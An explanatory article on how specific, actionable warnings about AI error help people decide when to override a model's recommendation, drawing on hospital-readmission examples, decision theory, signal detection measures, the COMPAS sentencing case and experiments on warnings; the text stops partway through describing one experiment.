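# Actionable warnings about AI error: how people know when to override a model

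## What is an actionable warning about AI error?

An actionable warning about AI error helps a person decide whether to accept an AI system's answer in a particular case or use another one. It describes the cases in which the system is likely to be wrong and includes an instruction for handling them. A general warning is only a statement that the system can be wrong. The difference matters wherever an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice, which researchers call an AI-advised decision. Such decisions occur in medicine, criminal justice, lending and hiring.

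Hospital discharge is a standard example. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special and costly outpatient programme. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, predicts whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days and recommends an action, which the doctor can follow or override. A notice that says "This system can make mistakes" applies equally to every patient, and the doctor presumably knew as much already. The doctor could act on a notice that says "This system is often wrong about young patients with low blood pressure. For them, ask the discharge nurse for a separate assessment" by checking the age and blood pressure on the chart and calling the nurse if the patient fits the description. This weakness is hypothetical, and Bansal and colleagues use it to illustrate a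 simple pattern of errors.

Overriding the system means rejecting its answer and using another. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. If the general notice makes a doctor warier of all the classifier's answers, the doctor will accept fewer wrong ones but also reject more right ones, which may be no improvement.

Both terms refer to behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance, what a person does, from trust, a state of mind. People can rely on a system they don't much trust because they want to save time. For example, a doctor may tell an interviewer that a classifier is unreliable and then follow it all afternoon. A warning that changes only what the doctor says about the classifier has not worked.

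Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The power to override is of little use to someone who cannot tell which situations call for it, and awareness of a tendency to over-rely is only a general warning.

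The vocabulary fits chatbots less neatly. A classifier gives one answer, which the doctor accepts or rejects. A chatbot user may keep its argument but drop its conclusion, or absorb its framing of a question over several turns without accepting any particular claim. Where no answer is plainly correct, Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining the terms by outcomes. Overreliance then means relying on the system and missing the goal, and underreliance means missing a goal that only reliance on the system would have reached. The accept-or-reject distinction still works for questions with a checkable answer.

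### What a usable warning contains

The notice about young patients with low blood pressure is better than the general one but still incomplete. A usable warning needs a condition, an error rate under that condition, an alternative, and a point at which to switch to it.

The reader must be able to recognise a warning's condition before knowing the right answer. "Take care when the system misjudges the risk" fails this test because a doctor who could spot the misjudgement wouldn't need the warning. The condition must also concern things the reader can see. Bansal and colleagues point out that a doctor and a classifier often have different information. The doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed medicines, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may have the latest trends in the patient's physiological state. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at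 Hospital Discharge* found that the apparent performance of one readmission model depended heavily on diagnosis coding and on returns that the hospital may have planned. A doctor can usually check whether a patient already has a return booked, but the influence of diagnosis codes is probably much harder for the doctor to see.

A condition can be recognisable and still too broad. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) studies failure patterns, which describe in words the kinds of case that a model often gets wrong. Its example of an overly broad pattern is "complex problem solving", which might cover many of a model's correct answers as well as many of its errors.

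The warning therefore needs a rate. Stringham and colleagues stress that "often" does not mean always, so a doctor who overrides the classifier for every young patient with low blood pressure will reject some correct predictions. Whether overriding is worthwhile depends on how many. The rate must also be measured for the model in use. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared several readmission scores with patients' actual readmissions. In Maryland, 12.73% of low-income patients had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The LACE index, one such score, marked 17.60% of them as high-risk, while an unmodified model from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, applied to a smaller sample, marked 10.67%. A warning that the score exaggerates the risk for low-income patients might suit a hospital using LACE but mislead one using the federal model.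 These figures are also group averages, so they do not give the share of individual predictions that are wrong, which is what the doctor at discharge would want.

Error rates also go out of date when a model is updated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that a 95% accurate readmission model is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate model that errs on elderly patients. The doctor is now wrong about the model in the cases where they trust it most. A written warning would go out of date in the same way, so it should include the model version it applies to.

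A warning's usefulness also depends on what the person can do instead. Stringham and colleagues describe turning the failure pattern "linear equations in one variable" into the instruction "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). The instruction states a clear condition but offers no alternative. As the same researchers note, someone who cannot solve the equation unaided may correctly judge that the model is unsafe here and still get a wrong answer. The discharge nurse is a real alternative only if the nurse is on duty, has time before the patient leaves, and is right more often than the classifier about these particular patients.

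The last element is the switch point, the error rate at which switching to the alternative becomes worthwhile. Stringham and colleagues write that if a model is wrong one time in four on a group of cases, that rate might seem too low to bother people about in many uses, but may deserve attention in medical diagnosis. They recommend that designers set such thresholds with the people affected, or else test the teaching of failure patterns at a range of thresholds, which they concede could be prohibitively expensive. The writer of a warning may know the error rate well without knowing how serious a mistake would be for the reader.

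With invented figures, the complete notice for the doctor might read: "Of the last 100 patients under 40 with low blood pressure, this system got 45 wrong and the discharge nurse got 15 wrong. We ask for the nurse's assessment wherever the system is wrong more than one time in four." Most interface designers would want something shorter, and a hospital could cut it to "patient under 40 with low blood pressure: call the discharge nurse" if someone had first counted the errors and chosen the threshold.

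These elements match fairly well the factors that Ibrahim and colleagues take from earlier models of reliance. On that account, people decide whether to rely on a system based on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. An error rate relates to the system's chances of being right, a switch point to the stakes, and information about the alternative to the person's own chances of being right, which warnings about AI seldom cover.

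Notices now in use supply some of this. *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes this one: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important information." The condition for checking is importance, which depends on how much harm an error would do, so the user still cannot tell where errors are likely. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) used a similar warning in its instructions for a chatbot about food assistance in Indiana. When an answer could have significant implications, for example for eligibility, the chatbot was to add that its information "may not be entirely accurate". It was also to refer users to agency staff when the stakes or the risk of inaccuracy were high. This gives applicants an alternative, but the chatbot must still judge when its own answers are risky.

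The companies' help pages go further. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates and definitions, fabricated quotations and citations, and overconfident answers to ambiguous or complex questions. Any reader can see that an answer contains a citation and look it up, but cannot recognise a wrong date without knowing the right one. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* mentions questions about current events, which a user can also recognise in advance. Neither list includes error rates, so a user learns what to look out for but not how much checking is worthwhile.

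### Two definitions of "actionable"

The word "actionable" has a more general meaning in research on explaining AI systems. Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability work actionable if it yields insights that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a human decision that would not have been made without the insight. Applied to warnings, this strict definition excludes any notice that changes no decision, even if the notice is accurate.

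They treat actionability as a matter of degree, along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely someone has specified the action, from a vague suggestion that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. The notice about young patients with low blood pressure would score fairly high on concreteness, but near zero on validation until somebody compared doctors' decisions with and without it.

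Orgad and colleagues also list what different audiences do with such insights. End users "trust or override" the output or adjust their behaviour. Their position paper offers a standard for judging research, with examples, but includes no experiment on whether people override better when a warning meets that standard. They call for studies with human subjects because, they say, explanations have not reliably improved people's performance.

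For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed 9 doctors and 5 teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined being attending physicians who choose drug doses with an AI system's recommendation, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. As they talked through a static mock screen, the participants described what they would want to know and what they would do with that information. The researchers used the transcripts to build a catalogue that connects 12 kinds of information with 60 actions. Of these actions, 13 take place within the system, 17 take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague, and 30 are what they call mental state actions, such as setting expectations or judging the model's performance.

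The researchers counted 2,190 instances of mental actions, compared with 200 interactions with the system and 270 external actions. One doctor, asked what actions would follow from seeing the variables behind a recommendation, struggled to name any and settled on trusting the application more. Mansi and colleagues count this as an action, arguing that beliefs shape what people later do. That is reasonable for designing explanations but too broad for judging warnings, because a warning fails if it changes people's beliefs without changing their decisions. The 13 types of interaction with the system include accepting its output but not rejecting it. The closest are editing a response and correcting the data.

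The interviews are more useful for showing what information people lack. One teacher, considering a system with 95% accuracy, asked "But what happens to the other 5% that are not correct?" and wondered whether the people affected would know how to put things right. Another thought a good accuracy figure would be reason enough to use the information. Cross-references to sources that participants already trusted, such as practice guidelines, state standards and the medical database PubMed, came up most often. People can check these sources when the system's answer looks doubtful. Speed also mattered. One doctor wanted a reply to a medical query within about 20 minutes, and a teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error. However, the 14 participants were describing what they would do in an imagined situation. Mansi and colleagues call the work formative, and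 they did not measure whether any kind of information led to better decisions.

### Why a model fails and when it fails

An explanation of why a model fails and a description of when it fails are useful to different people. Suppose the readmission classifier does badly on young patients with low blood pressure because its training data contained few of them. An engineer who learns this can collect more data and retrain the model. The doctor can't retrain it and only needs to know which patients to send to the nurse. Orgad and colleagues partly make this distinction in their list of audiences, where engineers who deploy a system want explanations for its errors so they can debug it. For end users, though, they pair the choice to trust or override with a "high-level rationale in human terms", which is closer to a reason than to a list of risky cases.

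Other papers put more weight on the cases in which a model errs. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) proposes a theory that a good mental model of an AI system consists of explanations of when it errs. The paper compares the error boundary, which separates the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong, to a map. In *Hello AI* (2019), an interview study, 21 pathologists saw a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer and wanted to know far more than the reasoning behind any single prediction.

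An explanation of why a model errs can sometimes be turned into a warning about when it will. If an engineer explains that the readmission model has no data on whether patients take their medicines, a doctor can work out that the prediction is less reliable for a patient who does not take them. The explanation is useful here because the doctor can check for the cause of the error in a particular patient. An explanation that the training data came from too few hospitals would give the doctor nothing to check. Researchers can also turn explanations into warnings themselves, and Orgad and colleagues cite work that uses a model's internal mechanisms to predict its errors on unfamiliar kinds of data.

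An explanation also doesn't have to help anyone make a decision today. Orgad and colleagues concede that the field needs exploratory work without immediate use, but they complain that researchers too rarely keep track of what their findings make possible. They give the example of a 2021 paper that described certain layers in a language model as a kind of key-value memory. The paper recommended no action, but it helped prompt later work on correcting a model's behaviour by editing its weights.

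## When is it right to override a model?

A person should override a model when following its answer has a higher expected loss than the best available alternative. To find the expected loss of an action, multiply the cost of each mistake it could lead to by the chance of that mistake, then add up the results. Suppose every wrong discharge decision costs the hospital the same amount, L. If the readmission classifier is wrong about a certain kind of patient with probability p, following it costs pL on average. An alternative that is wrong with probability q and takes staff time worth k costs qL + k. The doctor should override when p is greater than q + k/L. If the alternative is free, the doctor should use whichever source is wrong less often about patients of this kind.

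A doctor can be right to override the classifier even when it is usually correct. Reversing a yes-or-no answer improves accuracy only when that answer is more likely to be wrong than right. But a doctor who puts the answer aside and assesses the patient afresh only has to be more accurate than the classifier. The error rate that justifies overriding also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a patient who later returns does more harm than giving someone an unneeded place in the outpatient programme, the doctor should override "low risk" answers at a lower error rate than "high risk" ones.

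### A worked example

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of 1,000 patients, a doctor working alone is wrong on 20%, and all mistakes are equally harmful. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is just as likely to be wrong on a patient whether or not the classifier is. A doctor who knows only these averages should accept all of the classifier's answers and be wrong 10% of the time.

Suppose a general warning then leads the doctor to set aside a fifth of the answers, without knowing which are likely to be wrong, and decide those cases unaided. The error rate is now 10% for four-fifths of the patients and 20% for the rest, which averages 12%. If a stronger warning led the doctor to set aside half of the answers, the average would be 15%.

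A specific warning identifies young patients with low blood pressure, who make up a fifth of the total. The classifier is wrong about 35% of them and 3.75% of everyone else, so its overall error rate is still 10%. If the doctor overrides it only for the young patients with low blood pressure, mistakes about them come to 4% of all patients and mistakes about everyone else to 3%. The total is 7%. (Automatically reversing the classifier's answers for the flagged patients would raise the total to 16%, since it is right about 65% of them.)

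The same warning can do harm if the doctor also finds these patients difficult. If the doctor is wrong about 40% of them, overriding the classifier leads to an overall error rate of 11%, which is worse than ignoring the warning. The warning must then point to a third option. If the discharge nurse is wrong about 15% of the flagged patients, calling the nurse lowers the overall error rate to 6%.

Another option is to consult a second doctor, which doesn't require knowing where the model fails. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. With the figures above and a second doctor as good as the first, the error rate would be 7.2%, and 26% of patients would need a second opinion. In the paper's reanalysis of ten datasets, on topics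 from skin cancer to fake news, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases. However, the 7.2% estimate assumes independence, which was too generous. When the first person had rightly disagreed with the AI, the tie-breaker agreed with that person only 47% of the time.

### When a check is worth its cost

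The doctor can also check an answer before deciding whether to keep it. If a check takes time k and always finds and corrects an error, it is worthwhile when the expected loss without it, pL, is greater than k. Suppose a wrong decision is as bad as losing ten hours of staff time, and a check takes 30 minutes. At the average error rate of 10%, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is one hour, so a doctor who knows only the average should check the answer for every patient. With the specific warning, the expected loss is three and a half hours for a flagged patient and 22.5 minutes for any other, so the doctor should check only the flagged fifth. The average loss per patient, counting both checks and remaining mistakes, then falls from 30 minutes to 24.

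Real checks miss some errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models chains of AI agents in which each may inherit an error from the one before. A stronger check is worthwhile if the extra effort it takes is no more than the loss from an error, times the chance of an inherited error, times the extra share of errors it catches. The model lowers this limit further because the next step may go wrong even when its input is correct. By the same reasoning, if the nurse's check catches 60% of the classifier's errors about flagged patients, it is worth at most 2.1 hours. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds the effort of redoing the work after someone finds an error. It also allows for checks that take more effort as they become more thorough, from spotting obvious slips to recomputing the answer or consulting an expert.

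*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy has two thresholds when one sign of error is easy to get but imperfect, and a reliable check takes more resources. The decision-maker accepts the model's answer below the lower threshold, rejects it above the upper one and uses the reliable check in between. If the doctor could only accept, reverse or check the answer, the thresholds would be a 5% and a 95% chance of error, based on the figures above.

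As a model becomes more accurate, fewer of its outputs are worth checking, but people may also skip checks that are still worthwhile. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon points out that an employer must pay more to motivate careful inspection as AI improves, because workers think they are unlikely to find anything. Employees who have to do the checking but don't bear the consequences of a missed error will stop checking too soon.

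### What a warning is worth

Information has value for a decision only if it could change the best action. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a signal as the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has it, minus the payoff of the best fixed action without it. In the paper's example, a person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so taking the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above one third. A forecast that raises the chance from 5% to 20% is informative but has no value for this decision, because leaving the umbrella at home is still the best action.

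By this measure, the general warning in the example is worth nothing to a doctor who already knows that the classifier is wrong 10% of the time. The specific warning is worth three percentage points to the doctor who misjudges 20% of the flagged patients, and nothing to the one who misjudges 40% and has no nurse to call. Even a precise warning would be worthless to a doctor with a 20% error rate if the classifier misjudged 15% of the flagged patients and 8.75% of the others, because the doctor should still accept every answer.

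A general statement about a model's errors can be useful if it changes the reader's decision in every case. A doctor who believed the classifier was wrong only 2% of the time would see no point in a 30-minute check, but learning that the true rate is 10% would justify checking every patient. "This system can make mistakes" gives no rate, so it is unlikely to have that effect.

The value of information is also an upper limit on what real people gain from it. When Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment on spotting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the information considered. People's unaided judgements contained about 15%, and their judgements after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a family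 of common loss functions, the actual gain from AI advice equals its value to an ideal user minus a penalty for imperfect use, so the gain can be negative. In the worked example, the general warning has a value of zero and a penalty of two percentage points.

### Criterion and discrimination

A warning can change how often people accept a model's answers, or how well they tell wrong answers from right ones. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. For the doctor, the signal is a wrong answer from the classifier, so overriding a wrong answer is a hit and overriding a right one is a false alarm. Among the 1,000 patients, the classifier gives 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones.

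| What the doctor overrides | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | d′ | c | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 10% |
| A random fifth | 20 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 0 | 0.84 | 12% |
| A random half | 50 (50%) | 450 (50%) | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| The flagged fifth | 70 (70%) | 130 (14.4%) | 1.58 | 0.27 | 7% |

The final error rates assume that the doctor alone is wrong 20% of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for the two measures, in a proposal for testing how well people check AI-assisted work. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

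d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′ (d-prime), is discrimination, which is zero when the doctor overrides right and wrong answers at the same rate. The second, c, is the criterion, which is higher when the doctor is more reluctant to override. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make z infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count before calculating.

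The sterner general warning lowers the criterion from 0.84 to 0 and leaves discrimination at zero. The specific warning leads to the same number of overrides as the milder general one, 200, but 70 of them catch an error instead of 20. (The criterion differs between these two rows because its zero point lies midway between the bell curves for right and wrong answers, which move apart as discrimination improves.)

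The best criterion for overriding a model depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Under the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a person should override when the evidence is at least a certain number of times as common with wrong answers as with right ones. This threshold is the odds of a right answer times the harm of a needless override, divided by the benefit of a justified one. For the doctor, the odds are 9 to 1. A needless override introduces an error 20% of the time and a justified one corrects an error 80% of the time, so the threshold is 9 × 0.2/0.8, or 2.25. Young patients with low blood pressure are 4.8 times as common among the classifier's wrong answers as among its right ones, so the doctor should override it for them. For a doctor who is wrong about 40% of these patients, the threshold rises to 6, and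 overriding would introduce more errors than it corrects.

People can be poor at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43. People also switched too rarely overall, given that the AI was right in 77% of cases. A general warning would probably have made them even more reluctant to accept good advice.

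### Formal models of reliance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, draw a similar distinction and measure both effects by the loss each one causes. They consider only cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person sides with the AI. In the example, the doctor and the classifier disagree on 260 patients. The classifier is correct for 180 of them and the doctor for the other 80.

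The framework compares people with two standards. The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever source is better on average, which is 90% here. The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each source is to be right, given everything visible in the case, and always follows the one more likely to be right. If age and blood pressure are the only helpful details on the chart, the benchmark is 93%.

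A person can fall short of the benchmark by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, which the researchers call reliance loss, or by siding with it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To separate the two, they calculate what an ideal decision-maker would score at the person's own reliance level. The doctor who overrides a random fifth of the classifier's answers scores 88% and sides with the classifier in 80% of disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who sided with it equally often would score about 91.9%. Discrimination loss therefore accounts for 3.9 of the five missing points and reliance loss for 1.1. The ideal reliance level is about 68%, so by the framework's measure this doctor relies on the classifier too much. Even so, the doctor would do better to accept every answer than to keep overriding at random.

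The team that ran a 2021 experiment with law-school admission questions suspected that participants relied too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the experiment and reached a different diagnosis. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but almost all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, asking people to judge a case before seeing the AI's prediction brought their reliance closer to the ideal level but slightly increased discrimination loss, the loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases. The main estimates give the ideal decision-maker an unrealistic advantage because they treat the observed results as complete knowledge of each kind of case, but a coarser estimate supported the same conclusions.

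The framework also defines a good decision by what the person could have known at the time. Even a doctor who makes the best possible use of the specific warning accepts 30 wrong answers and overrides 130 right ones. Some overreliance and underreliance therefore remain under the best possible policy, and an experiment that reports only counts of these errors cannot show how much people could improve.

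### How much a person and a model can gain together

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises a review of 106 experiments, which found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The paper gives an example in which the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In that case, people should have accepted every AI answer unless they had some way to pick out the errors.

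The possible gain depends on how often the doctor and the classifier are wrong about the same patients. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 2% of patients, so always choosing the correct answer when either one gives it would be 98% accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong about 8% of patients, and the limit falls to 92%. At a correlation of two-thirds, the doctor is wrong about every patient the classifier is wrong about, and so cannot correct any of its errors unaided.

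In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026; not the Guo of the reliance framework) prove that a rule combining two members' answers and confidence ratings can beat the better member only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. The theorem does not cover discussions that might produce a new answer. Among 4,000 pairings of people and image-recognition models, those below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3. The paper's simple formula for the threshold is valid only for accuracies near 50%. For the doctor and the classifier, it gives 3.1, although no correlation can exceed 1. The paper supports the general point about shared errors, but a hospital could not use this formula to decide whether a doctor should override the classifier.

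Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that even accurate confidence is not enough to decide when to override a model. They assume that each party is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance turn out positive. Any fixed rule for combining such probabilities will do worse than the least accurate party in some settings, unless it essentially always defers to the same party. For example, a doctor might be 95% sure about each of 100 patients and right about 95 of them. If the classifier disagrees about exactly the five the doctor misjudged, the doctor will be wrong every time they override it.

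The theorem makes an exception for a party that is both completely certain and calibrated about a case. Otherwise, a guarantee requires either independent errors or data on how the two parties' answers relate to the truth. A specific warning that gives error rates for both the classifier and the alternative supplies some of that data.

### What follows if people misjudge their own accuracy

The ideal decision-maker in the 2024 reliance framework knows how accurate the person is in each kind of case. Researchers can estimate this by recording people's answers before and after advice, but doctors rarely have such a record. Peng and colleagues assume calibrated confidence, and Guo, Wu and Yiu allow only limited departures from it, but *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) cites research that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy.

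A good warning can still lead to a bad decision if people misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose the nurse is unavailable. A doctor who is wrong about 40% of the flagged patients but believes the figure is 20% will override the classifier and raise the error rate from 10% to 11%. A doctor who is wrong about 20% but believes the figure is 40% will accept the classifier's answers, leaving the error rate at 10% when it could have been 7%. If the nurse is available and both doctors know that the nurse is wrong about only 15%, they will call the nurse and the error rate will fall to 6%. A more overconfident doctor, who is wrong about 40% but believes the figure is 10%, will still decide alone, and the error rate will be 11%, five percentage points higher than with the nurse.

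Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Some of them received estimates from an AI assistant that was more accurate than the average participant. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the assistance. According to INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), which describes the journal version, accuracy rose by nearly seven percentage points on average, and by nearly ten among people with low ability and accurate self-assessments. The experiment randomised access to the assistant but not calibration, so some other trait of well-calibrated people may explain part of the difference.

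AI advice can also make people worse at judging their own accuracy. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence moved toward the AI's while their accuracy stayed the same. When this shift made their self-assessment worse, it was usually because they became overconfident, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions.

People must also judge how much of the AI's evidence they already have. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one positive finding, the chance of disease is 6.5%, and after two independent ones it is 83.1%. But if both findings rest entirely on the same features of the same X-ray, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes this agreement for independent confirmation may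 see no reason to override the AI or order another test. In a study described by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, radiologists made a similar error by counting shared information twice. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. On average they did no better with the AI than without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them.

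## Why do general warnings often leave decisions unchanged?

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider an algorithm's risk scores at sentencing, provided that written warnings came with them. The algorithm, COMPAS, is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Loomis's sentencing judge had cited the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation, and Loomis argued that this violated the right to due process. The court disagreed, but it required any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score to include four cautions:

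- The method is proprietary, and this has prevented disclosure of how the tool weighs different factors and arrives at its scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as likely to reoffend.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

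The court also expected judges to remember that the scores are based on group data, so the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

These warnings don't help a judge decide which scores to discount, or by how much. The secrecy of the method and the lack of a Wisconsin validation study affect every score in the state equally. The caution about minority offenders comes closest to identifying when a score might be wrong, but it mentions only "questions" and gives no error rate, so a judge who took it seriously would have to guess how much to adjust the score.

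The court had more precise evidence available. Its opinion cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones, though the developer disputes this. A California study found that the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard of accuracy but the scale for violence did not. Wisconsin's corrections department had even said that an offender who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision, will score medium or high for violence "even though the offender never had a violent offense". A judge could recognise such an offender from a file. The warning would still need an error rate, because some of these people may well become violent, but it is much closer to being actionable than anything on the court's list.

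The court predicted that its cautions would "enable courts to better assess the accuracy of the assessment". But in *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, a note on the ruling by the privacy group EPIC, the law professor Danielle Citron warns that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction".

### The Wisconsin warnings in an experiment

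Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's approach on 878 US lay people with jury experience. Participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

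*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, lists several variations that rule out some obvious explanations. Warnings in plain language gave essentially the same results as warnings in legal language, and adding that the machine's predictions had low accuracy made no difference. The warnings also had no effect on participants who made no decision before seeing the prediction, so the result can't be explained by people sticking to an earlier decision. Including more cases of violent crime changed nothing.

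A warning can shift a person's estimate without changing their decision if the estimate stays on the same side of their threshold, as with the rain forecast and the umbrella. With so many people and cases, though, large shifts should have pushed some estimates across the threshold. The shifts were probably small, or people moved their thresholds along with their estimates.

Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small, statistically weak effect. The effect became clear only when the researchers added strong graphical warnings, which made participants less likely to follow the machine's advice. However, they followed it less when it was closer to the truth. In signal-detection terms, the strongest warning made people readier to override and worsened their discrimination between good and bad advice. Perhaps they rejected predictions that clashed with their own impressions of defendants,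 and those impressions were wrong more often than the predictions.

The participants were lay people making bail decisions, so judges might respond differently at sentencing. But the experiment does not support the court's assumption that a list of general weaknesses helps people give each score the right weight.

### Doubting an answer, checking it and changing a decision

A warning can fail at several points between when someone reads it and when they make a decision. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to the chatbots and assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients, students and employees. They distinguish reliance from two steps that may come before it, skepticism and verification, though studies often conflate all three. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need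 checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which may or may not reveal an error.

A person can doubt an AI's answer, check it or judge it correctly without doing the other two. An airline passenger may doubt a chatbot's account of the refund policy but not look it up, or look it up and misread the page. Another passenger may reject a correct answer without checking. A general warning mainly encourages doubt. It does not make checking easier or suggest which answers to check first.

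Researchers have seldom observed the whole sequence from skepticism to verification to reliance. All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a warning fails to change behaviour, it is therefore often unclear whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

Two experiments in the review suggest that doubt alone is not enough to change decisions. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements it had generated. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) gave medical students ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses, with or without the standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not change how much the students followed the advice.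 Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, although they are among the easiest for an organisation to add.

The review suggests that disclaimers give organisations limited protection from liability. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website. An organisation can also weaken its own disclaimer by advertising the same system as reliable.

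### Instructions to stay sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether encouraging distrust directly helps. They ran four experiments with 61 participants in the laboratory and 70 online. Each person classified 216 images alone, then did so again in a second session with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Two experiments used geometric shapes of two types, and the other two used a mix of real photographs and AI-generated pictures. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and then returned to 90%.

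One group read that the AI was very good at the task but might still make some errors, and that they should use its advice. People in the other group read similar information but were told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They also read that some errors would be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

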